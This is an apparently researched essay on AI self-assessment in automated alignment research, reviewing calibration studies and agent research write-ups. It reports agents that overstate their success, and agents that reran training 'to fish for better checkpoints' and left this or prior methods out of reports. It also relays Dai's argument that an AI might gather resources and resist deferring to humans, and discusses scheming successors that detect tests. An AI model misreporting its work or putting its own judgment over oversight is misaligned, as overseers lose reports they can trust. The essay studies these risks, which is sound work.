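An AI doing alignment research sees few of its own mistakes, according to Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They too assume that the AIs doing the research aren't scheming. In the plan they examine, each generation of AIs helps people estimate the probability that the next generation isn't scheming, and people deploy the next generation if the estimate is high enough.

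They contrast two ways that aligning the next system could fail. The AIs and the people may know that they haven't found a way to align it, in which case they can stop. Or they may produce a convincing safety assessment that contains an error, and deploy a misaligned system because they believe it is aligned. The AI has a reason to defer only in the first case, when it knows it has failed. In the second, its confidence may also reassure the people who might otherwise have checked.

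In most fields, later work exposes such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, but abandoned the idea after experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity. The mistake did little harm in the meantime. A misaligned AI could do catastrophic harm before anyone found the error in its safety assessment, so Bowkis and colleagues argue that researchers can't rely on trial and error. Without trial and error, an AI also lacks a record of confirmed failures from which it might learn how often it is wrong.

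Research on making AIs more capable gives much better feedback than alignment research does. An AI can train a model, score it on a benchmark, change something and try again. An AI that does this well will have good evidence that it is a skilled researcher, and it might extend that confidence to alignment, where it has much less evidence.

Bowkis and colleagues identify two tasks as especially hard to check. One is judging what indirect evidence shows. Researchers can't safely give an advanced AI the chance to do serious harm, so they use proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on deliberately misaligned models, and tools that read a model's internal activity. They then have to judge how well the results predict the behaviour they care about. For example, if a successor answers a thousand test questions honestly, someone must still judge whether it would report a flaw in its own research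 when the report would lead people to shut it down. An AI doing this research can run the test perfectly and still get that judgment wrong, and no test score would reveal the error.

The other task is combining pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 50% chance that its successor has a serious fault, and it runs ten tests. A sound successor passes every test, and a faulty one has a 50% chance of passing each. If the tests are independent, a faulty successor has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing all ten, so after ten passes the AI puts the chance of a fault at about 0.1%.

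But suppose all ten tests assume that the successor can't tell a test from real work, and there is a 20% chance that this assumption is false. If it is false, a faulty successor behaves well in every test. Overall, a faulty successor therefore has a just over 20% chance of passing all ten, and the chance of a fault after ten passes is about 17%. With the payoffs in the earlier successor example, an AI that puts the chance of a fault at 0.1% builds the successor alone, but at 17% it should decline. The AI may report every test result accurately and still make this mistake, because it treats the tests as independent when they share an assumption.

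Ten more tests of the same kind would leave the chance of a fault at 17%. One test that didn't depend on the assumption, and that a faulty successor would pass half the time, would lower it to 9%. The AI therefore has good reason to look for different kinds of evidence, but only if it doubts the assumption. An AI that noticed the shared assumption but gave it only a 1% chance of being false would put the chance of a fault at about 1% and would still build alone.

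Dependencies between results in real research are harder to trace than this. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that rely on the same theory of what drives a model's behaviour. They add that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them seem to, and that new dependencies can appear suddenly. For example, if a successor learns to manipulate its own training, every result that ruled this out fails at once.

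Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to find them harder to catch in AI research. Training on human approval tends to remove only the errors that people notice. AIs also make mistakes that people rarely would, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Copies of the same model share weights and training data, so they tend to make the same errors. AIs may also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and they may eventually use arguments that people can't follow. The problem grows once AIs also design the measures, because a flaw in a measure affects all the research that relies on it.

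These are mainly reasons why a *human* would miss an error. An AI might catch some errors that people miss, since it could presumably follow its own argument where a person couldn't. But human approval may also have shaped the AI's idea of good research, in which case it will check its work by the same flawed standard it used to produce it. A second copy of the AI is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer, because it tends to overlook the same things. An AI that didn't take this into account could ask ten copies of itself for a review and count their approvals as ten independent pieces of evidence.

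### Faults that appear only under new conditions

An AI gets some feedback on alignment. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models often state their intentions in their written reasoning. An AI that worked on such models could learn a good deal about how often its methods fail. But Gillen argues in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* that this kind of learning stalls before the AI finds the worst faults.

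Gillen compares the task to building a cargo ship that the builder can test only on a lake. The builder fixes the leaks and drag that the tests reveal until the ship passes every test. But the customer wants to know whether the ship will survive a mid-ocean storm after ten years of wear. To answer that, the builder has to work out how the ocean differs from the lake, including how much stress the largest waves cause and how quickly salt and sea life weaken the parts. A builder who just fixed whatever went wrong on the lake would have little reason to expect the ship to survive.

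For an AI, the equivalent of the storm comes after it has helped run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself, dropped habits it found unhelpful and thought hard about why it does what it does. Gillen uses human examples to show how a fault could stay hidden until then. People may have desires they never think about because they see no way to fulfil them. Or someone may behave well by imagining what a mentor would say, but consult the imaginary mentor only on subjects where the mentor knows more, and so less and less as they learn.

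The easiest way for developers to get rid of bad behaviour in a model is to train it against examples of that behaviour. The behaviour then goes away, but developers can't tell whether they have removed its cause or just taught the model to pass the tests.

An AI that builds a successor has to predict what such changes will do to the successor. Gillen accepts that an AI may notice some problems in itself by introspection, but thinks that for most of the important changes it is in the same position as a human researcher, speculating about conditions it hasn't experienced. Neither wanting the successor to be safe nor having a good record supplies the missing information. A shipbuilder whose last fifty ships passed every test on a lake still doesn't know how many would survive the ocean.

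A commenter asked why the AI couldn't report a problem as it begins to run into it, while it still wants to help. Gillen conceded that this could happen, for example if the mentor's influence faded gradually and the AI felt that it should tell someone. But Gillen expects many of these changes to happen quickly, because changing a belief usually takes little further thought once attention is on the right question. Commenters objected that people often keep habits long after they stop endorsing them, and that people who lose their religion often do so in stages.

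A lack of skill may be easier to notice in time than a change of aims. If each successor were only slightly more capable than the last, an AI could predict how its successor would behave and check whether its predictions were getting worse. If they were, it could ask for help before it made a disastrous mistake. This works only if aligning successors gets harder gradually, and if the AI is predicting the things that will eventually go wrong.

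Gillen imagines in detail the faults that could survive all the tests, and concludes that this way of developing AI is almost certain to fail. Gillen admits that the exercise could exaggerate the risk by encouraging people to invent implausible faults, or understate it because people focus on how they meant the design to work. A commenter who largely agrees with Gillen thought some people may reject the argument because they expect the ocean to be much like the lake, in which case a ship twice as strong as the lake requires would be enough. The commenter thinks current training is very different from what such an AI will meet in use. The ship analogy doesn't show who is right, but it gives an AI a good reason to distrust a confident estimate that rests only on tests it has already passed.

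### Training that discourages doubt

An AI can use that reason only if it can think freely about where it might be wrong. Dai argued in December 2025 that alignment training could interfere with this.

The argument starts from the claim that a good alignment researcher must understand the nature of values. Philosophers haven't settled what values are, so Dai thinks a competent researcher should currently be uncertain or confused about them. But some possible answers count against serving human wishes. If there are objective moral truths, for example, perhaps an AI should follow those truths when they conflict with people's wishes. An AI that takes this possibility seriously can't be completely sure it should be aligned with people. Training that pushes it to be sure also pushes it away from good reasoning about values.

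Dai suggests several ways this could turn out. The AI might become convinced that there are no moral truths, because that fits best with never doubting its alignment. It might say it is uncertain about ethics in general but avoid applying that uncertainty to its own values. It might also keep its doubts and hide them, though that would be a kind of deception, and so a different problem. An AI that avoids certain thoughts about its own values may reason badly about AI values in general, which is a serious weakness if it has to judge a successor's values. It would also be unlikely to notice the weakness, because noticing it would require the thoughts it avoids.

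Dai was unsure how much weight to give the argument, which is philosophical rather than experimental. It seems to hold only if alignment training must demand certainty, and that may not be the case. People keep their promises without having settled the foundations of ethics, and an AI could likewise accept human correction while being openly unsure what justifies it. A commenter also suggested having one system do philosophical research and another follow instructions.

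An AI that doubts its own skill has more reason to let people check its work, but one that doubts whether human values are right may have less. Dai thinks a philosophically competent AI should perhaps gather resources and keep its options open until it has solved moral philosophy. Developers would rather train an AI to be confident about accepting human oversight and unsure of its own technical work. But training may not separate the two kinds of doubt. If developers reward an AI for affirming that its values are sound, it could also become less willing to look for faults in a successor it has given the same values.

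Ordinary feedback can discourage an AI from doubting its work. If the people who rate the work prefer reports that look complete and successful, the AI will learn to write such reports. Bowkis and colleagues note that current models already oversell unfinished work. This doesn't prove that the models believe what they write, but an AI that has mostly learned to present its work as finished may get little practice in asking whether it is.

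### Knowing that the field is unreliable

An AI can expect to have made a mistake without finding it. An author can believe every sentence in their book and still expect it to contain errors, because almost all books do. Similarly, an AI could read about how alignment methods have failed and how much researchers disagree about them, and conclude that its successor may well have a fault it can't see. In the successor example, a chance of a fault above about 14% is enough reason to decline, so the AI needs only a roughly accurate estimate of that chance.

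The best reply to these arguments is that an AI could recognize that it is bad at alignment without being able to identify its particular mistakes. Research on people gives this some support. The weakest students in McIntosh and colleagues' study were poor at telling which puzzles they had got wrong, but they were less confident overall. Kruger and Dunning doubt that many of their readers would challenge Michael Jordan to a game of basketball. A shipbuilder can know that a lake isn't an ocean without knowing which bolt will fail. Even Gillen describes one good outcome in which engineers or AI agents realize that they aren't nearly good enough at finding and fixing problems, and push for a pause and for designs that people can understand better. They could realize this without finding any particular hidden fault.

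General doubt works best for rare and important decisions, such as whether to release a successor. It applies equally to every case, so it leads to the same choice every time, as with the imaginary AI that states 60% confidence on every task. If that choice is to ask for a review before each release, people can probably keep up. But they can't review every small judgement in a research project, such as which behaviours to test for or how to interpret an ambiguous result. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even apparently clear-cut tasks are full of such judgements. A reviewer can't use general doubt to decide which ones to check.

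The AI can also lose its doubt as it gathers evidence. Suppose it starts with a 30% chance that its successor is faulty, based on the field's record. If the successor passes the same ten tests and the AI treats them as independent, that chance falls to 0.04%, and the AI no longer sees a need for review. If the AI instead allows a 20% chance that the tests share a false assumption, the chance of a fault stays at about 8%, and the AI asks for review. It therefore has to doubt its tests as well as its successor. Many people who know that a kind of project usually fails still expect their own to succeed because it seems to be going well.

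An AI's starting beliefs about itself matter a great deal when feedback is poor. In Jansen and colleagues' simulations, people who were worse at judging their own answers relied more on their starting beliefs, so their estimates of their scores were more alike, whatever their true scores. An AI that starts out humble about alignment would probably stay humble, but poor feedback would do little to correct one that starts out confident.

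A very capable AI will also have an argument for confidence that Kruger and Dunning's students didn't have. The failures it has read about were those of human researchers and weaker AIs, and it may do better than all of them on every task that anyone can score. It could reasonably doubt that their record applies to it. The best answer is that success on tasks with clear scores may be weak evidence of ability on tasks without them. But to accept this answer, the AI has to judge what indirect evidence shows about its own ability, and it may be bad at judging that.

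An AI that thinks everyone is bad at alignment, including its human reviewers, has no obvious reason to prefer a reviewer's opinion to its own, especially if it has beaten human researchers at the measurable parts of the work. Dai raises a similar difficulty for corrigibility, since an AI more competent than its overseers would often have to accept wrong corrections.

Even so, general doubt gives the AI a reason to wait or decline, because neither requires anyone to judge the successor correctly. If the AI in the successor example thinks that the successor has a 30% chance of being faulty and that its reviewers do no better than guessing, it has no reason to ask for a review, but it still shouldn't build the successor. Declining would mean giving up everything a good successor might do because of a possible fault that the AI can't identify, and explaining this to people who have just watched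 the successor pass ten tests.

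## How accurately do language models predict their own success?

Researchers have compared models' confidence with their results on ordinary tasks, such as answering questions and repairing programs. The models usually had some idea which tasks they would fail, but they overestimated how often they would succeed. On hard software tasks, the success rate they expected was at least twice their actual rate.

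### Questions with known answers

Early results were encouraging. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, which are weak by today's standards. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities the largest model gave its answers closely matched how often they were correct, and larger models were better calibrated. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got much worse, because the model was biased against that option.

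They also had models write an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. Answers that a model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. Judging their own answers was harder for models than judging answers people had written, since they tended to find their own plausible. Models did better when they saw five of their own attempts at a question before judging one of them, at least when the answers were short.

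Another experiment by Kadavath and colleagues comes closest to testing meta-competence. They had a model answer many trivia questions 30 times each, then trained it to predict, from the question alone, how often it would be right. On new trivia questions, the largest model was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. Without further training, it reached 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.69 on writing Python functions, 0.62 on mathematical word problems and 0.61 on completing stories, and its calibration on these tasks was often poor. A model could do fairly well by learning which questions are hard for everyone, so they also compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, so the predictions were at least partly about the model itself.

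Most of these models had only learned to predict text. Companies usually then train a model with human feedback, and Kadavath and colleagues briefly examined some models with this extra training, which seemed very poorly calibrated. The training pushes a model towards whichever responses earn the most reward, so its probabilities become too extreme. A single adjustment that flattened the probabilities largely fixed this on three tests, but the researchers warned that more intensive training might cause problems that such an adjustment couldn't fix. Later studies have mostly asked models to state their confidence in words. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) summarizes that research as showing that stated confidence is typically higher than accuracy, by an amount that varies with a model's size and its later training.

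Training can also make confidence more accurate if it rewards accuracy. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small, older model that carries out household tasks in a text-based simulation. At every step the model estimated its chance of eventually finishing the task, and it received a higher reward the closer the estimate was to the outcome. The average gap between confidence and success fell from 42 percentage points to under 12, and the model completed as many tasks as before. From its first step, the trained model could predict which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was worse at predicting which of several attempts at the same task would fail. An AI with this pattern might rate aligning a successor as difficult and still fail to detect that a particular successor is misaligned.

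### Accepting and declining paid work

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success before starting work. They began with 1,140 short Python tasks. For each one, they showed a model the task, told it that failing could be a very serious mistake, and asked it to estimate its chance of solving the task in one attempt. They had it attempt the task separately. They switched off the private reasoning that some models do before answering, so that a model couldn't solve the task before making its prediction.

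All the Llama, GPT and Claude models tested overestimated their success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would succeed at from tasks they would fail. More capable models were not generally better at predicting their own success, but more capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to be better at distinguishing the two kinds of task.

Barkan and colleagues then offered each model nine programming contracts, one at a time, which it could accept or decline. A correct solution earned $1 and an incorrect one lost $1. They showed the model the results of its earlier contracts and instructed it to treat a failure as a sign that it had been overconfident. They used only tasks that all the models had solved or all had failed, though they replaced some tasks for two models that came out later. They ran all 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable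 tasks, so the odds of success were even. A model that accepted or declined every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that predicted its success perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline contracts, accepting only about half of those offered by the fifth, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, though Claude Opus 4, a larger model, did worse than every Sonnet. All the models remained overconfident. After a run of tasks of which they could solve only half, they still expected to solve more than half of the next ones.

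Sonnet 3.5 earned more because it became more selective after failing, without getting any better at predicting which tasks it would solve. For example, suppose a model can sort the contracts it is offered into a better half, where it will solve 65% of the tasks, and a worse half, where it will solve 35%, which gives an AUROC of 0.65. It breaks even if it accepts every contract, but makes an average of 30 cents per contract if it accepts only the better half.

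Sonnet 3.5 became pickier by accepting contracts only when its estimated chance of success was higher than the stakes required. With $1 to gain and $1 to lose, a contractor who cared only about average profit would accept any contract with more than a 50% chance of success. Barkan and colleagues found that all the models were risk-averse, so a modest drop in their estimates led them to turn down many more contracts. In the successor example, an AI could likewise make up for a moderate error in judging itself by giving failure more weight. This remedy worked for Sonnet 3.5, even though its estimates were still too high.

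They also checked whether the models acted on their estimates. Nearly every decision fitted a cut-off, with the model accepting contracts above a certain level of confidence and declining those below it. They conclude that the models chose roughly rationally and lost money because their estimates were too high. This is a fairly weak test of rationality, since any consistent cut-off is rational given some attitude to risk. The models also had to state their estimate and decision in the same line, which may have encouraged them to make the two agree. An AI that isn't asked for an estimate might act without considering one.

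### Watching the work go wrong

An AI that is building a successor can revise its estimate of its chance of success as it works. To test this kind of revision, Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 real problems from open-source software projects. A model could make up to 70 tool calls (running a command, for example) on each problem, and it re-estimated its chance of success after each one. The instructions stated that the accuracy of these estimates counted, not whether the model solved the problem.

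The researchers expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each problem, but for most models they didn't. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their confidence rose quickly on the problems they would go on to solve, so at first they got better at telling success from failure. Then it rose slowly on the problems they would fail, and by the later steps they were worse at telling the two apart than at the start. Several recovered when asked to reflect on the solution they had submitted. But only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than after their first step. The models that did their usual private reasoning in this experiment judged themselves no better than the others did.

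A failing attempt can look like progress to the AI making it. The AI has found a likely cause of the problem, edited some files and perhaps passed a few checks that it wrote itself. Each step gives it a small reason for confidence, even if it found the wrong cause.

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in five open-weight models answering questions that required long web searches or expert knowledge. The models stated their confidence at every step. Halfway through, confidence barely separated the attempts that would succeed from those that would fail, with an average AUROC of about 0.60, and the figure was still below 0.70 when the work was 90% done. Li and colleagues think this is partly because the models kept changing direction, which makes confidence in the current approach a poor guide to the final answer. On one set of questions, 87% of attempts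 included at least one explicit change of approach, and the average attempt included more than eight.

At the very end, the AUROC jumped to 0.85. Compared with its earlier average, confidence rose by 15 points on correct answers and fell by 6 points on incorrect ones. So models can sometimes judge finished work well. However, the answers to these questions are unusually easy to check. A model may take hours to find a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador, but once it has a name, it can check each clue against that person's biography. Finished software is harder to check by looking at it.

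### Judging finished work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, collected estimates of success before, during and after work on 100 hard software tasks. A typical fix changed about a hundred lines of code across four files. For each model tested, one agent did the work and a separate agent built on the same model gave the estimates. The estimating agents could read the code but not change it. Before the work, they saw only the task and the existing code. Afterwards, they also saw the proposed fix. In a further test, the researchers told them to look for bugs in the fix before giving an estimate.

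The table gives the average estimates, with AUROC in brackets.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate before the work | Estimate after the work | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

After finishing the work, the models overestimated their success by 34 to 55 percentage points. The AI in the successor example made a ruinous decision with a smaller error, 27 points. The models also erred mostly toward overconfidence. Across all the tests, 62% of the estimates for failed fixes were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful fixes were below 30%.

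All three models were slightly worse at telling their successful fixes from their failed ones after doing the work than before it. With only 100 tasks, none of the differences is statistically significant, so they don't show that having less information helps. But there is no sign that seeing the finished work helped, which is surprising because a fix should be easier to judge once the model can see it.

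One explanation, which Kaddour and colleagues suggest, is that before the work an agent can only consider what makes the task difficult, while afterwards it has a fix to look at and tends to assess whether that fix looks reasonable. One task involved adding support for a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. The agent that judged the task in advance gave it a 45% chance of success, because the biggest risk was getting the setting's exact internal name right without a reference. The agent that saw the finished fix gave it 82% because the logic seemed sound. The fix failed. The later agent had focused on the tidy code and hadn't considered whether the name was right, which was the useful question.

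An AI could make the same mistake with a successor. Before training begins, it may have a good idea of what makes alignment hard. Once the successor is polite and has passed its tests, the AI may just check whether everything looks in order. It would do better to write down its worries before training and return to them at the end.

### Telling a model to look for bugs

Asking the models to look for bugs made all three less overconfident. Ordinary reviewers put the chance of success at 70% or more in 72% of the cases where the fix had failed, compared with 45% for bug-hunting reviewers. One failed fix added an identifier to the list of data that a library catalogue retrieves. An ordinary reviewer found this sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the data further, found that another part of the program would drop the identifier before anyone saw it,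 and gave the fix 25%. Looking for bugs raised the cost of each review from $0.23 to $0.52.

Asking a model to find faults in a fix could help because it finds real ones, or it could just lower the model's estimates for all fixes. Kaddour and colleagues tested this by comparing how far the estimates fell for good fixes and for bad ones. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 11 points on fixes that worked and 12 points on fixes that didn't, so the search didn't help it tell them apart. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell by 8 points on good fixes and 16 on bad ones, and Gemini 3 Pro's by 5 and 18, so searching for bugs does seem to have given these two models real information about which fixes were bad. These differences could still be due to chance.

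Uniform pessimism is easy to produce without a bug hunt. The researchers rescaled GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary estimates with a standard formula fitted to the known results, which made the calibration almost perfect. But rescaling doesn't change the order of the estimates. If a model has an AUROC of 0.58 and its estimates are rescaled to match a success rate of 35%, it will give nearly every task an estimate close to 35%, much like the imaginary AI that gives 60% to everything.

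In two studies, changes in confidence during a task did not reliably separate success from failure. Kaddour and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter point, which is below its real success rate. Its confidence fell on 97% of the tasks and, if anything, fell slightly more on those that went on to succeed. Barkan and colleagues had found that Claude Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked. The two studies used different models and tasks. Barkan and colleagues also asked the agent doing the work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked an onlooker and told it to consider whether there were signs of confusion.

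### When several models agree

Asking several models instead of one may not make the prediction more reliable. Before starting work, the three models Kaddour and colleagues tested all made the same prediction, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks, and they were right in only 13% of those cases. The models came from three different companies, so this is a worse problem than an AI consulting ten copies of itself.

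The models' average estimates help explain why they agreed so often. Gemini 3 Pro put its chances of success at 99% on average, and the others were also optimistic. Three forecasters who always predict success will always agree, so their agreement gives no information about the task. After the bug hunt, the models agreed on only 44% of the tasks and were right in 38% of those, so their agreement was somewhat more meaningful but still wrong more often than not. The bug hunt took place after the work, when the models could also see the fixes, so the prompt may not account for all of the change.

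On a sample of 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini both rated GPT's fixes higher than Gemini's, by 23 and 19 points respectively, so the models weren't simply favouring their own work. Both were overconfident about both sets of fixes. A developer who asked a rival company's model for a second opinion on a successor could get the same overconfident judgement and mistake it for independent support.

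### Newer models

These results are getting old. The newest models in Barkan and colleagues' study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and companies have since replaced all the models that Kaddour and colleagues used. Current models would solve many of the tasks that those models failed. A model that succeeded on 90% of those tasks couldn't be overconfident by more than 10 points on average, so a 50-point gap would be impossible. It remains an open question whether newer models judge themselves better on the tasks that are still hard for them.

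In October 2026, Suvarna and colleagues repeated the test of advance predictions with tasks that an AI does by typing commands into a computer. They compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with public weights, with two models small enough to run on a personal device. GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one, while the small models were overconfident by between 22 and 41 points. All three models predicted that they would do worse on the harder benchmark, but their predictions fell less than their results did.

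The small models' estimates were sometimes almost unrelated to their abilities. For one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 then solved it in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B in none. The other small model, Tmax-9B, is a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training on this kind of work. On the easier benchmark, that training raised its success rate from 42% to 55% while its average prediction stayed close to 80%, so it became less overconfident mainly because it got better at the tasks.

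Stronger models were also better at recognizing success. Suvarna and colleagues collected 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task in the easier benchmark and asked every model to pick one that had worked. A random choice would succeed 42% of the time and a perfect judge 85%. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded 54% of the time and GLM-5.2 65%. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B had succeeded in only one of its 32 attempts but scored 31 as successes. McIntosh and colleagues found that people who are bad at a task have the same trouble.

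So models may get better at predicting their own success at a kind of work as they get better at the work itself. That would help much more with software than with alignment, because an AI that is still bad at alignment would, like the small model, be bad at predicting its own success.

More knowledge hasn't reliably made models more likely to admit ignorance. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reports that the model ranked first for accuracy on a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, but fifteenth for how often it refuses or admits ignorance when it would otherwise answer wrongly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did. It therefore gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net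 score is about the same.

A model may also have doubts that it doesn't express. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was in fact unsure of. Nearly all of this research depends on what models say about their confidence, so it may underestimate their self-knowledge. Whether a model hides its doubts or has none makes little difference to the person relying on the answer, but a model that hides them would need to learn to report what it already knows.

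### Forecasting the world

AI systems have become very good at stating probabilities in one area, forecasting real events. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI systems and professional forecasters estimate, for example, the probability that a company will file for a stock-market listing by a certain date. Metaculus scores the forecasts once the outcomes are known. To do well, a forecaster needs to be both well calibrated and good at discriminating.

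In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the ten best bots scored 20 points per question below a team of ten professionals. In spring 2026 it was 1.25 points behind, over 99 questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the gap had fallen to 0.26 points by the summer, a difference far too small to show that the professionals were really better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. On another benchmark, AI systems have probably caught up with people who have exceptional forecasting records, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). In August, bots held five of the top ten places in an open Metaculus contest, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). A year earlier de Neufville, who works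 with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

AI systems can evidently handle probabilities, so their overconfidence about their own work must have some other source. Part of the explanation may be how people ask the question. Metaculus tells the simple bots it enters to describe a scenario in which the answer is no before they give a number, and to remember that the world usually changes slowly. This is somewhat like telling a reviewer to look for bugs. A question about the news also doesn't come with a finished piece of work that looks convincing.

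The bots' results also depend partly on the people who build them. The winner of the spring tournament ran several kinds of research in parallel and combined the forecasts from repeated runs. None of Metaculus's own simple bots made the top ten that season, although they used strong models. The competing developers had years of resolved questions to learn from, and could drop whatever had made their forecasts worse. Combining more bots' forecasts helped only up to a point. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored 12 points per question below the professionals.

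A forecaster predicting whether Claude Opus 4.5 would fix a piece of software would start with how often it had fixed similar ones, which was about 27% of the time. A model that predicted 27% for every task would have been far better calibrated than any of the judging agents. An AI could forecast its own success the same way if someone had kept a record of its results.

### From coding to alignment

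None of these researchers asked a model to predict whether its alignment work would succeed. Applying their results to that case takes some care, because every method that reduced the models' overconfidence, except the bug hunt, depended on known outcomes. The contractors who learned to decline had seen which of their solutions failed. Hathidara's model was trained on the results of its own attempts, the rescaling formula needed a list of successes and failures, and the forecasters' builders had questions whose outcomes were already known. An AI that has just trained a successor has no such record to learn from.

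One possible answer is to correct an AI's confidence on coding tasks, where outcomes are plentiful, and hope that the correction carries over, but evidence from Kadavath and colleagues is discouraging. When they trained their model to predict its own success on trivia alone, it was mostly *under*confident on mathematical word problems. When they added arithmetic, coding and story completion to the training, it got better at distinguishing the word problems it would solve from those it wouldn't (AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.75), but it became *over*confident. These models were old and much weaker than current ones, and all the tasks had definite answers. Still, if a correction can change sign between trivia and school mathematics, we can't assume that one based on coding would be right for the AI's confidence in a successor.

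For the same reason, the overconfidence measured in coding doesn't prove that AIs are equally overconfident about alignment. They could be less so if general doubt about the field keeps their estimates down. Li and colleagues' results also suggest that a model can judge its finished work well where it can check the result piece by piece. Some alignment work can be checked this way, including work on the well-measured failures that Chen and colleagues' agents reduced.

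Models seem more likely to overestimate their success on alignment work than on the tasks in these studies. In Suvarna and colleagues' study, overconfidence grew as the tasks got harder, and aligning a very capable successor is presumably harder than repairing a catalogue. The reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study went wrong by accepting work that looked sensible, and a flawed safety assessment can look sensible for much longer than flawed software can. Kaddour and colleagues note that their tasks have objective criteria for success, and that overconfidence may take a different form where the criteria are ambiguous, as in scientific work, where hypotheses and experimental designs have no clear correct answer to compare against.

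The finding most likely to carry over is that models tend to act on whatever estimate they have, because it doesn't depend on whether the estimate is right or can ever be checked. If an AI is 97% sure of its successor, it will probably act with that much confidence. In software, a developer can check how often a model was right the last hundred times it gave an estimate of 97%, and discount the figure accordingly. Models have made fewer than a hundred such predictions about successors, and most of those are still disputed.

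## Do AI research agents report the weaknesses of their own work?

An AI that has trained a successor will usually hand over a report with it, and the people in charge will decide what to do largely from that report. If the AI writes plainly about what might be wrong, people can check its work properly even if it never asks them to. In the coding studies, researchers asked the models how likely they were to have succeeded. In ordinary research, people may not think to ask, so they rely heavily on what an agent mentions unprompted.

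AI research is also closer to alignment work than fixing software is, because the agent has to choose what to try, interpret the results and decide when they are good enough.

### Rediscovering a training method

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether agents can invent a machine-learning technique on their own. Epoch AI chose a recent human invention called SDPO, in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper that introduced it. Epoch AI gave each of them 3,000 hours on specialized processors, without internet access, and told them to develop a new technique that beat a strong existing one.

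On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it also made training much slower. After accounting for the slowdown, the part of the technique that kept to the task achieved only 15%. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all.

Both models wrote up their work as if it had succeeded. When they got stuck, they had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The transcripts show that both models recognized this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both models also explained in detail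 techniques that did little, and barely acknowledged the existing methods they had drawn on. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue, but they left out what a reader most needed to know.

Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by building on a partial version of SDPO, but didn't mention SDPO in its account, even though it had searched the code for that name. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO, gave up after several bad results, and presented a change that added little to its score as its main novelty.

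Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating, real confusion or incoherent behaviour. Whatever the cause, a person would have to check all the agents' research carefully, which makes the agents much less useful.

### Two unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a task with no single score to beat. They had an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to answer the central question from each of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results as they would conference submissions. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, processor time for experiments and full web access.

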